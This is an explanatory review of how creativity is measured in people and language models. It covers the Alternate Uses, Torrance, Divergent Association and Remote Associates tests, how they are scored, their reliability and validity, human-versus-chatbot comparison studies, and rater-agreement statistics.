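# Scoring originality and creativity in humans and AI systems: the measures and their validity

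## Creativity tests, their scores and what makes a score valid

Psychologists have measured creativity with short standard tests since the 1950s. A person lists unusual uses for a household object, finishes a drawing or links a few words, and then a rater or a computer program scores the answers. Some US states use these scores to pick children for gifted programmes, and researchers use them to study where good ideas come from. Researchers have recently also given the tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared their scores with people's. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, tabulated eight such comparisons. People scored higher in some, models scored higher in others, and one was a tie. Domanti and colleagues attribute the conflicting results largely to differences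 in method, including how each study collected and scored its answers.

### What counts as creative

Most researchers define a creative idea as one that is original and fits its task or purpose. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012), but psychologists had used versions of it since the 1950s. Different authors call the second requirement usefulness, effectiveness, value or appropriateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for including it, which goes back to Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters may be new, but nobody would call it creative.

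The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, she describes creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not copy it.

Not everyone accepts the second part of the definition. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They argue that the device may still be creative, although it is no good even for its own purpose. Psychologists who build tests have mostly kept the two-part definition.

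How the two parts combine matters once someone wants a number. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, point out that adding them goes wrong: an airplane made of cinderblocks would earn a respectable total on originality alone, and so would a reinvented wheel on usefulness alone. They multiply instead. With originality O and utility U each between 0 and 1, their score is

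C = U^α × O^β, where α + β = 1.

With equal weights, the score is the square root of O × U. In an invented example, painting with a fork gets O = 0.2 and U = 0.8, for a score of 0.4. Laying the fork down as a bridge for ants gets O = 0.9 and U = 0.4, for a score of 0.6. Telephoning the moon with it gets O = 1 and U = 0, for a score of 0, because any idea with U = 0 scores 0 whatever its O.

Kim and Runco also let researchers multiply the score by further factors, one of which is the maker's intention. They set that factor to zero for anything a machine makes alone, so its score is zero whatever its quality. By contrast, studies that give tests to language models judge only the output, as Domanti and colleagues observe. They count an output as creative if people would call it creative coming from a person.

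### Four tests

The **Alternate Uses Task (AUT)** goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford and colleagues in the 1950s. According to *Alternate Uses*, the test's page on the site of its publisher, Mind Garden, a person sees six objects, each with its ordinary use beside it ("BRICK (used for building)"), and lists up to six other uses for each. A use counts only if it is feasible, differs from the ordinary one and is not too vague. Researchers now often run a looser version, in which people list as many uses as they can for one or two objects in a few minutes.

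Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) analysed answers of this kind in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*. They used data from 81 psychology students, who had three minutes per object to suggest uses for a shoe and a fork. One student suggested painting with the fork, and another suggested using it as a bridge for ants in an anthill. A fork can do both, so the two answers differ mainly in originality.

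E. Paul Torrance had taught "difficult" pupils in rural Georgia and wanted a way to spot abilities that IQ tests missed. His **Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking** date from the 1960s. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) describes their verbal and figural halves. The verbal half has six activities in 45 minutes, including listing unusual uses for tin cans, guessing the causes of a pictured event, and "Just Suppose", in which the person works out what would follow from an improbable situation. The figural half has three drawing activities of ten minutes each. In one, the person makes as many different pictures as possible from 36 circles, for example by turning one into a clock face or joining two into a pair of handcuffs.

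In the **Divergent Association Task (DAT)**, a person types ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in all their meanings. Olson, Nahas and colleagues introduced it in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021) and collected answers from 8,914 people. A computer scores the list by how far apart the first seven valid words are in meaning. "Arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scores about 50, which is poor. "Bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree" scores 78, about average. "Hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scores 95, and almost nobody passes 100. Half the participants in the first study finished in under 90 seconds.

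In the **Remote Associates Test (RAT)**, which Sarnoff and Martha Mednick published in 1959, a person sees three words and must find a fourth that links them. For "age", "mile" and "sand", the answer is "stone", which makes Stone Age, milestone and sandstone. The score is the number of correct answers.

Psychologists classify the RAT as a test of convergent thinking, the search for a single best answer. They classify the AUT and the DAT as tests of divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question. The Torrance Tests mostly measure divergent thinking, though Torrance later added scores for qualities such as humour and storytelling. None of the four tests has much to do with sustained work such as writing a novel or designing a bridge.

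### Four scores, and several ways to get one of them

Scorers traditionally give an AUT answer sheet four scores. Suppose someone has written five uses for a fork: paint with it, scratch your back, comb a doll's hair, rake the soil in a flowerpot, and lay it across an anthill so that the ants can walk from one side to the other.

Fluency is the number of valid answers, here five. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of answer. One scorer might group scratching and combing as grooming and count four kinds, while another might reasonably count five. Elaboration is the amount of detail, which many researchers measure by length. The ant bridge answer has far more detail than "paint with it". Originality is how uncommon, remote or clever the ideas are, and it gets most of the attention in creativity research.

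The four scores overlap. Torrance dropped flexibility from the figural form because it rose and fell almost exactly with fluency. The more answers a person gives, the more likely it is that one will be unusual, so fluency alone can make a person look original. A longer answer can also look more original, since a rater may like the ant bridge partly because its author described it in detail.

Researchers can't count originality directly, so they score it in several ways. They may score rarity, giving an answer points when few other people in the same sample gave it. They may ask trained human raters to grade each answer, typically from 1 to 5. They may also have a computer measure **semantic distance**. The computer turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. In an example from Domanti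 and colleagues, someone uses a shovel to throw tennis balls for a dog. The angle between the embeddings of the object and this use is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of .37, so the distance is .63.

The newest method is a **scoring model**, a language model trained on human-rated answers to predict the ratings of new ones. OCSAI, which appears in many recent studies, was trained on 27,217 AUT answers. Some researchers instead use a general chatbot as an **LLM judge**, prompting it to grade answers without this training.

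These methods can score the same response differently, and Forthmann et al. note that the field has no firm consensus on how to score divergent thinking. So a claim that a model "beat humans at creativity" is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used, which score was reported and how it was produced.

### Reliability

A score is reliable if it comes out nearly the same when nothing relevant has changed, for example when the same person retakes the test two weeks later or a second rater grades the same answers. Researchers usually report reliability as a correlation, written r, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one.

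The tests do fairly well by this standard. When 50 people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, Olson and colleagues found that the two sets of scores correlated at r = .73. They compare this with earlier work in which people repeated the same AUT items after a month and their scores from human raters correlated at .61 to .70. The two raters who graded the fork and shoe answers reached .93 on a related measure of agreement.

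But counting the letters in each person's fork answers would give an almost perfectly repeatable score that has nothing to do with creativity. Mednick also reported a high reliability for the RAT, .92 in one sample of college students, but in 1971 Blaine Worthen and Philip Clark concluded that the test measured sensitivity to language and not creative potential.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. Strictly speaking, it is a property of the interpretation, not the test. A score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) might be decent evidence that someone makes wide-ranging associations but very poor evidence that they can paint. Three kinds of evidence are common.

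**Agreement with other tests.** If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of .50 between DAT scores and AUT originality among 57 participants they had selected by hand for following the instructions closely. The correlation was .32 among all participants in the same study, and also .32 in a second group of about 225. It fell to .13 in a larger group who gave only one use for each of two objects.

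Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them, so even two tests of exactly the same ability would not be expected to correlate at 1. The ceiling is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .73 for the DAT and about .65 for the AUT, that is √(.73 × .65), or about .69. The observed .32 is a bit under half of that, so the two tests seem to measure something in common but also to differ a good deal.

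Olson and colleagues argue that the DAT agrees with established tests about as well as those tests agree with one another. That is fair, but agreement among established measures can be weak. One study found a correlation of only .06 between verbal and figural performance on the Torrance Tests. Alabbasi and colleagues take this to mean that the two halves measure different creative abilities, and they recommend that schools give both. A sceptic could equally question whether both halves should be called measures of creativity.

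**Prediction of real achievement.** A creativity score should help predict who later writes, invents or discovers things. Evidence of this is slow to collect. Researchers followed schoolchildren who first took Torrance's tests in 1958 for half a century, and people still dispute what the results show. Baer (2011), arguing against the Torrance Tests in a published debate, remarked that the validity studies can be read in very different ways and presented two reviewers' conflicting summaries.

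**Independence from general ability.** Intelligent people with large vocabularies tend to do well on most verbal tests. If that fully explains their AUT scores, the AUT is just another intelligence test. A creativity score should therefore correlate only modestly with IQ and predict creative achievement better than IQ alone does.

In the study where the DAT correlated at .13 with AUT originality, it correlated at .16 with success on four short problems: two of the RAT type, one insight puzzle and one analytical problem. Olson and colleagues count the .16 in the DAT's favour because earlier research links such problems to creativity. It could also reflect general verbal ability, and there are too few items on either side to distinguish the two explanations.

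### When equal scores mean different things

All of the evidence above comes from comparisons among people. Comparing two groups' scores also requires **measurement invariance**, which means that a given score reflects the same level of the same ability in both groups.

Here is an invented example. Two school classes take the AUT with a fork, and raters grade originality from 1 to 5. Both classes average 3.0. The week before, however, the second class happened to read a web page of clever things to do with forks. Let θ stand for a class's real ability to come up with ideas, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the scores behave like this:

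- first class: expected score = 1 + 0.4 × θ
- second class: expected score = 2 + 0.4 × θ

The web page adds one point to the score at every level of ability. An average of 3.0 corresponds to an ability of θ = 5 in the first class, which did not see the page, and θ = 2.5 in the second, which did. If the teacher switches to a brick, which the page did not cover, the first class still averages 3.0 and the second drops to 2.0.

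Researchers look for this problem by comparing items, as in the switch to a brick. They check whether the gap between two groups stays about the same from item to item, given each person's overall level, and they suspect any item that breaks the pattern by favouring one group. This check misses an advantage that is the same on every item. If the second class had read about forks, bricks, shoes and everything else on the test, the extra point would have appeared on every item and looked just like extra ability. Only evidence from outside the test could reveal it.

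Similar averages also don't show that a test can be used unchanged across groups, since the two classes in the example had identical averages. Olson and colleagues suggest that the DAT can be used unchanged across ages and genders because age, gender and the other demographic facts they recorded explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the problem in the example.

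This condition is much harder to meet when comparing people with language models. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text, which may well include lists of unusual uses for forks. Its fluency score also reflects something different. In the data that Domanti and colleagues analysed, the students produced 15.6 ideas on average across the two objects and ChatGPT-4o produced 43.8. The students spoke their ideas aloud with a three-minute limit, so their count partly reflects how fast ideas came to them. A chatbot types out a long list in seconds, so its count mostly reflects how long a list it tends to write.

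The DAT has the same problem. Olson and colleagues read a high score as a sign of divergent thinking because a person who names seven nouns with distant meanings has presumably had to push aside the obvious associations. A program that draws nouns at random from a dictionary doesn't do this, yet Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that none of the language models they tested scored higher than such a program.

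## The case for giving AI systems the same tests as people

Researchers have a good argument for giving chatbots the same creativity tests as people, even if a program can do well on the DAT by drawing nouns from a dictionary. Psychologists can't watch a person have an idea, so they score what the person wrote and call people creative based on the scores. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, point out that the standard definition of creativity also judges the idea, whatever process produced it.

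If a creativity test is good enough for people, the fair way to test a chatbot is to give it the same instructions, mix its answers in with people's, and have raters score them without knowing which is which. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) review research finding that people think more highly of an artwork when told that a human made it, so a rater who knows which answers came from ChatGPT may mark them down for that alone. A separate standard for machines is hard to write without deciding the result in advance. Kim and Runco's intention factor, for example, turns every unaided machine score into zero, whatever the answers.

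### Chatbots catch up, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 people still clearly outperformed GPT-3 on the AUT. Stevenson and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3 and 42 Dutch students. The students did better on originality, surprise and flexibility, and GPT-3 did better only on usefulness, according to Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*.

By early 2023 the gap had narrowed. In *Artificial muses*, Haase and Hanel (2023) gave 100 working Americans three minutes per object to list uses for pants, a ball, a tire, a fork and a toothbrush. They asked five chatbots about the same objects: ChatGPT (then on GPT-3), Copy.ai, YouChat, Studio and Alpa.ai. Six raters, who didn't know the source of any answer, graded originality from 1 to 5 and agreed closely. The chatbots averaged 0.21 points below the people, with a standard error of 0.15, so the difference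 could easily be chance. A scoring model gave much the same result. Haase and Hanel concluded that the chatbots were as original as people. But five chatbots is a very small sample, and the data would also fit people leading by half a point, which is roughly the typical spread among people on this test.

GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, after the researchers had finished their study. They added it anyway, but only the scoring model graded its answers, because the human raters would probably have guessed that the new answers came from a machine. On average, 9.4 of the 100 people scored higher than GPT-4, ranging from 29 people on the ball to none on the tire.

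Koivisto and Grassini ran a more controlled comparison a few weeks later, with 256 people and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai. The objects were a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. People had 30 seconds for each and typically typed three ideas of one to three words. Without instructions on number or length, ChatGPT-3.5 always gave ten longer ideas, so the researchers told the chatbots how many ideas to give and limited each to three words. They also deleted "DIY" from the answers, because the chatbots used it far more often than people did and it raised an answer's semantic distance without changing the idea.

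In Koivisto and Grassini's study, six blind raters gave the chatbots' answers an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people's 2.47. The chatbots also led, by 3.61 to 3.18, when only the best answer from each person or chatbot session counted, and they scored higher on semantic distance. Part of the gap came from very low human scores. In 7% of trials, a person's best answer scored below 2, meaning that they gave an ordinary use, a confused one or no answer at all. No chatbot's best answer scored that low. The chatbots still led after the lowest-scoring people were excluded.

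The "best humans" in the title of "Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task" are the people with the highest scores in the sample. A chatbot got the highest rating only for the box, and the highest semantic distance only for the pencil. But the study compared 256 people with 33 chatbot sessions, so people had nearly eight times as many chances to produce an outstanding answer.

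*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same year, Guzik and colleagues found GPT-4 in the top 1% for originality and fluency on the Torrance Tests. The fluency score is not very informative for a chatbot. GPT-4 did worse on flexibility, as its ideas fell into fewer categories than people's, according to Hubert and colleagues.

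Hubert and colleagues dealt with fluency by matching. They tested 151 Americans and opened 151 separate GPT-4 sessions. If participant 52 gave six uses for a fork, GPT-4 session 52 had to give six as well. Both groups took the AUT, the DAT and the Consequences Task, in which a person imagines the results of something impossible, such as humans no longer needing sleep. GPT-4 scored higher on every item:

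| Item | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AUT, fork | .79 | .84 |
| AUT, rope | .68 | .79 |
| Consequences, no more sleep | .67 | .71 |
| Consequences, walking on hands | .67 | .73 |
| DAT | 77.0 | 84.6 |

All of these scores are semantic distances, and no human rater read the answers. Hubert and colleagues also set no limit on length. GPT-4 used 15.5 words per AUT answer, compared with 3.4 for people, and 38.7 per consequence, compared with 5.5 for people. Length can affect automatic scores, so the AUT and Consequences results are less convincing than the result from the DAT, in which everyone writes single words.

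### The two large DAT comparisons

Because a computer scores the DAT the same way for everyone, researchers can run it on a scale that would be impractical with human raters. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used lists from 100,000 people, balanced for age and sex, and ran each model 500 times. Their main set of models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and several small open models. They later added others, the newest from June 2025.

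GPT-4 scored above the average person, and Gemini Pro was about level. No model reached the average of the top half of people, which is at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. GPT-4's best average was 85.6, higher than 72% of people, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues stress that the models fell short of the top half's average and conclude that current AI is unlikely to take over the most demanding creative jobs, but lists of ten nouns can't support that conclusion.

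Besides collecting word lists, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, for haikus, film synopses and very short stories, and measured how far apart in meaning the words of each text were. Human haikus and synopses scored higher than the models'. However, the people and the models did not take the same test. The human texts came from a poetry website and an online film database, and their writers had never seen the instructions. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suggest that these writers were more skilled than the general public. They had no human texts to compare with the models' short stories.

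The other large comparison is *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), which Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, according to the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science (2025), where Huang works. The models included GPT-4 and DeepSeek. In HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), Wang and Shen report that people and models both averaged about 79. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' from 70 to 85, so the best people scored well above every model and the worst scored far below.

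Shen finds the equal averages natural because language models learn from human text, so on average they should score as people do. If that were the whole explanation, every model would score near the human average, but models differ widely. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026), Zhuo, Tong and colleagues gave the DAT to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models scored higher, by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. An average of 79 across nine models therefore depends on which models are included.

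Most of the models in these comparisons are now old. GPT-4 is more than three and a half years old, and none of the AUT studies above tested anything newer. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues first posted their study in May 2024, and *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported hundreds of thousands of model results that September. It is doubtful that newer models have since pulled far ahead on the DAT. The later GPT-4-turbo scored lower than GPT-4, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the gains from size shrink as models grow, both on the DAT and in writing film plots. None of these studies shows how a 2026 model would do on the AUT with blind human raters.

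### Why the verdicts differ

Studies disagree partly because they compare AI with different groups of people. Hubert and colleagues' paid participants from an online panel averaged 77.0 on the Divergent Association Task. Zhuo and colleagues' 26,585 participants from 159 countries averaged 80.9, although both teams used essentially the same scoring formula. If scores in each group are normally distributed with the reported standard deviations, the same GPT-4 score of 85.6 beats about 92% of the first group and about 76% of the second.

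Differences in who took the test may help explain why Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 above 96% of people, while Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues put it above 72%. The people in Bellemare-Pepin's larger study had heard about the test from news articles, social media or friends and took it on its own website. People who seek out a creativity test probably try harder than people taking a paid survey. The two teams also ran GPT-4 differently. Chen and Ding had it always pick the most likely next word and found that adding randomness didn't help, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues got their best score with a lot of randomness.

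The wording of instructions affects models' scores too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher on the DAT when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told them to vary the etymology of their words, and lower when told to rely on opposites, since opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. Models also scored lower when Wang and colleagues told them to answer as da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs would.

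On the AUT, researchers have disagreed about what "the same test" even means:

| Study | Time per object for people | Request to the chatbots | Average originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and Hanel | 3 minutes | "What can you do with" the object, then "What else?" up to three times | No clear difference |
| Koivisto and Grassini | 30 seconds | Creative uses, in a fixed number, of one to three words each | Chatbots ahead |
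| Hubert and colleagues | 3 minutes | Creative uses, as many as a matched person gave, at any length | GPT-4 ahead |
| Carolus and colleagues, new conditions | 2 minutes | The same instructions as people, with no limits | Chatbots ahead |

Haase and Hanel did not ask for unusual uses. A chatbot that answered "eat with it" for a fork would have been following the prompt, so the tie they found between people and chatbots may understate what the chatbots could do. Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge that they deliberately restricted their chatbots, but without those limits raters would have been comparing short answers such as "cat playhouse" with whole paragraphs.

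Identical wording doesn't create identical conditions either, because a time limit constrains only the people.

### More time for people

There was already good reason to think that 30 seconds is too short, because people tend to give their obvious ideas first. Hubert and colleagues cite research showing that originality rises as people keep going, then levels off. In a meta-analysis that Carolus and colleagues cite, longer time limits raised originality scores. Another meta-analysis found that people do better when asked for both quality and quantity than for quality alone. Koivisto and Grassini's participants had 30 seconds per object and instructions that put quality first, and they typed about three ideas for each. Hubert and colleagues' participants had three minutes and gave about seven.

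Carolus and colleagues tested whether this had skewed the result. In January 2024 they recruited 100 English speakers and used the same four objects. Half worked under Koivisto and Grassini's conditions. The researchers gave the other half two minutes per object and told them to produce as many ideas as possible, and that quality and quantity both mattered. The chatbots were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Copy.ai and Google's Bard.

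Under the original conditions, the chatbots scored higher than people on both the average answer and each participant's best answer, as they had in 2023. Under the new conditions, they still scored higher on the average answer, but their lead on best answers disappeared because people's best answers improved while the chatbots' did not change significantly. This held for both blind raters' scores and semantic distance. In the raters' scores, the estimated gap in best answers fell to almost exactly zero, so the result is not just a real difference that failed to reach significance.

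The pattern makes sense because extra time gives a person more chances to come up with one good idea but doesn't make the typical idea better.

Carolus and colleagues changed the time limit and the instructions together, so nobody can tell which one helped. Their raters were student assistants with brief training, and they agreed poorly, with an agreement statistic of .41 overall and .30 for the chatbots' answers, where 1 is perfect. The matching result from semantic distance, which involves no raters, offers some reassurance. Bard gave no usable answers under the original instructions, so it took part only in the new conditions, where a weak chatbot could have slightly lowered the quality of the group's best answers.

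The replication also undercut the claim that the best humans outscore chatbots. The highest rating was 5 for both humans and chatbots, and the highest semantic distance was 1.20 for chatbots and 1.11 for humans.

Carolus and colleagues then gave a 30-item version of the RAT to 50 other people and, in ten sessions each, to the four chatbots. People had 15 seconds per item and averaged 13.2 correct. ChatGPT-4 averaged 24.2, ChatGPT-3.5 23.6, Copy.ai 20.4 and Bard 3.9, so whether AI outscored people depended on the chatbot. The chatbots' overall lead came from the medium and hard items, with no significant difference on the easy ones. The time limit could explain this pattern if 15 seconds is enough for an easy item but too little for a hard one. The items may also have been in the chatbots' training text.

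### Whether the process matters

All of these comparisons leave out intention and authenticity, which many people think are essential to creativity. Mark Runco, who co-wrote the standard definition that the comparisons rely on, argues that AI can produce only "artificial creativity" because a language model, unlike a creative person, doesn't mean to make something or express anything authentic in making it. Hubert and colleagues summarise a related point, that a model doesn't evaluate its own ideas, has no motivation to pursue them, and produces nothing until a person prompts it.

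In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, the philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli reaches a similar conclusion from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text. Zappulli thinks that creativity is a matter of seeing reality in new ways, and that this requires a living body that can try out different ways of grasping the world.

If creativity depends on how an answer was produced, no score for the answer could show that its author was creative. "Lay the fork down as a bridge for ants" reads the same whether a student spent a minute imagining the ants or a model produced it one word at a time.

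Haase and Hanel reply that the standard definition of creativity doesn't mention experience, emotion or moral understanding, so a machine doesn't need any of these to meet it. They add that people also mostly recombine what they already know, and that hardly anyone, human or machine, has world-changing ideas. Their claim covers only one part of everyday creativity, coming up with ideas. A person still has to notice the problem, put it to the chatbot and judge which answer fits.

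This argument works as a defence of a claim about products. Someone who needs ideas for reusing old tires can reasonably want the best list without caring about the intentions behind it. Runco disagrees with Haase and Hanel about what the word "creative" covers, not about any test result, so more data won't settle the disagreement.

Researchers don't always limit their claims to products, however. Hubert and colleagues conclude that AI has higher "creative potential" than their human participants. In a person, creative potential means a capacity that may later lead to creative work, so this is a claim about whoever gave the answers, and the product defence doesn't cover it. Hubert and colleagues partly concede this when they write that nobody can assume AI's potential would turn into achievement. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues are more careful. They use "LLM creativity" to mean only the ability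 to produce very dissimilar words or to bring diverse ideas together in a story, and they don't assume that models do this the way people do.

Another objection about process is that a chatbot may have copied its answer from its training text, and the product defence can't dismiss this one. A copied idea isn't new even to the chatbot, however original it looks to a rater. Koivisto and Grassini admit that their chatbots may have retrieved existing ideas. They also note, correctly, that people may do the same, although no participant has read nearly as much text as a chatbot is trained on.

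They suggest new tests for which no earlier answers exist, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues want tasks kept secret until testing. Most comparisons so far have used familiar tests instead. Haase and Hanel chose common test objects because their scoring model had been trained on human ratings of answers about those objects. That made the scores more dependable, but also made it more likely that the chatbots had been trained on good answers.

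## The case for human judges

In the AUT comparisons described above, researchers mostly relied on people to judge how original the answers were. The argument for using people is that a judge must know what forks are for and what people usually do with them to tell whether a new use for a fork is clever or far-fetched. A computer can count words or measure semantic distance, but researchers still need people to check whether those numbers track what people call creative.

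### Consensual assessment

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned this argument into a method, the **Consensual Assessment Technique**. It defines a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree" that it is (quoted in Jeffries, 2012, *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*). These observers must know the product's field. Amabile thought that nobody had objective criteria for creativity, and perhaps nobody ever would, but that people could recognise it when they saw it.

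The researcher first chooses a task that produces something judges can look at, allows many different responses and doesn't mainly reward a special skill such as drawing. Amabile, for example, gave children glue and identical sets of paper shapes and asked them to make a "silly" collage. The researcher then recruits judges who know the field, such as artists and art teachers for collages. The judges get no definition of creativity and no training, and they don't talk to one another. Each judge rates the collages in a different random order, comparing them with one another, not with the best art they have ever seen. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they treated "creative" as just another word for "well made". Finally, the researcher calculates how far the judges agreed. Their average rating becomes the collage's creativity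 score only if they agreed well.

The method works for writing as well as collages. Judges agreed very closely in their ratings of 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by eighth-grade pupils, even though the pupils had not all written to the same prompt. The method is also easy to apply to work by machines, because Amabile's definition doesn't depend on who made the product.

In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the consensual assessment technique, Cseh and Jeffries note that researchers consider it a "gold standard". Its main weakness is that it defines creativity by judges' agreement, so that agreement can't also be evidence that the judges are right. The jury of the 1863 Paris Salon, for example, knew the field and still rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*. A defender can reply that the technique measures what a field finds creative at a given time. That is reasonable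 to measure, but it is narrower than creativity itself. The difference matters when judges score AI systems, because a panel's taste may happen to suit the way chatbots write.

### Trained raters

Amabile's technique relies on expert judges and suits finished products. It is harder to apply to the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), where a study produces thousands of short answers, such as "paint with it" for a fork, and there are no professional experts to judge them. Researchers long scored these answers by rarity, which favours people who list more of them.

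In 2008 Paul Silvia and colleagues proposed having trained raters score every answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative). The instructions tell participants to be creative. Afterwards the researcher types up all the answers and sorts them alphabetically, so that raters can't see the handwriting, which answers came from the same person or how many that person gave. The raters read through the whole list before scoring anything. They then score each answer independently, with three qualities in mind:

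- **Uncommonness:** few people would think of it.
- **Remoteness:** it is far from the object's everyday use.
- **Cleverness:** it is witty, insightful or apt.

A rater gives one overall score, and strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. "Paint with it" is somewhat remote but fairly common, and might get a 2. The ant bridge is uncommon, remote and rather clever, and might get a 4 or 5.

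Silvia's method has judges work independently, as Amabile's does, but drops her rule against telling them what to look for, so their agreement means something slightly different. Art teachers who agree about a collage without instructions have presumably recognised something in it, but students who agree after studying the same guide may partly be showing that they learned the guide.

Baer, the critic of the Torrance Tests, used Amabile's technique on many kinds of work and found little correlation between the creativity ratings the same people earned in different fields. He concludes that creativity is not a general ability, so better scoring can't make a general test of it valid. If he is right, judges can still say which answers about a fork are creative, but their scores are a poor guide to who would write a good poem.

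### What agreement shows

Researchers usually report agreement as an **intraclass correlation**, or ICC, which compares how much ideas differ from one another with how much judges differ about the same idea. In this invented example, three judges rate four uses for a fork from 1 to 5:

| Use for a fork | Words | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint with it | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
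| Comb a doll's hair | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rake the soil in a flowerpot | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lay it across an anthill so that the ants can walk across | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Some judges are more generous than others. For example, judge A might give an average score of 2, judge B 3 and judge C 4. The most common version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) excludes these differences because they don't affect which ideas rank highest.

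The calculation first measures the spread between ideas. The four ideas' averages differ from the overall average of 3 by −1, 0, 0 and +1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Multiplying that sum by the number of judges (3) and dividing by one less than the number of ideas (4 − 1 = 3) gives B = 2 × 3 / 3 = 2.

Next comes the disagreement that generosity doesn't explain. Judge A usually scores a point below the average, so one would expect a 2 for the doll's hair, but A gave it a 3. Judge B, who is typically right at the average, gave it a 2 instead of a 3. The same two judges part ways in the opposite direction over the flowerpot. That makes four ratings that are each off by one point. Their squares add up to 4, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives E = 0.67. Then:

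ICC of the average = (B − E) / B = (2 − 0.67) / 2 = 0.67

This is the reliability of the three judges' average. The reliability of a single judge is (B − E) / (B + 2E), or 0.40. Papers report either figure, and the gap between them is large, so "ICC = .67" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is. Many researchers look for at least .70 before they use an average.

A high ICC shows that a similar panel would probably rank the ideas in much the same order. It doesn't show that the judges were responding to originality. In the table, longer answers never have a lower average than shorter ones, so the judges could have been rewarding detail, which would produce the same ICC.

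A researcher can also get a high ICC by adding judges. If single judges correlate at r with one another, the average of k judges has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With 100 judges and r = .10, the reliability is .92. The average is then very stable, even though almost any two of the judges would disagree.

The ICC also depends on how much the ideas vary in quality. If every answer is about equally good, B is small and even excellent judges get a low ICC. This may partly explain why Carolus and colleagues' raters agreed less about the chatbots' answers (.30) than about all the answers together (.41), since a chatbot's answers tend to resemble one another.

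Agreement can be much higher. The two raters who scored the Italian students' fork and shoe answers reached .93. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the combined ratings of five trained judges had average reliabilities of .83 for novelty and .75 for usefulness across six problems. By the formula above, a single judge in that panel would have a reliability of about .49 for novelty and .38 for usefulness, so one person's rating is a noisy measurement even after training.

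### A ceiling for automatic scorers

Disagreement among judges also limits how well an automatic scorer can appear to perform. Researchers test a scorer by correlating its scores with human ratings, and no scorer can predict the part of a rating that comes only from one judge's mood. As with any two tests, this correlation has a ceiling, which for a perfectly consistent scorer is the square root of the human ratings' reliability.

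For the novelty ratings in Hu and colleagues' study, a perfect scorer would be expected to correlate at about .91 with the five-judge average but at only .70 with a single judge, whose ratings are less reliable. Domanti and colleagues report that OCSAI, the scoring model trained on AUT answers, correlates at .81 with human raters. That is impressive if the highest correlation the raters' reliability allows is .85, and less so if it is .95.

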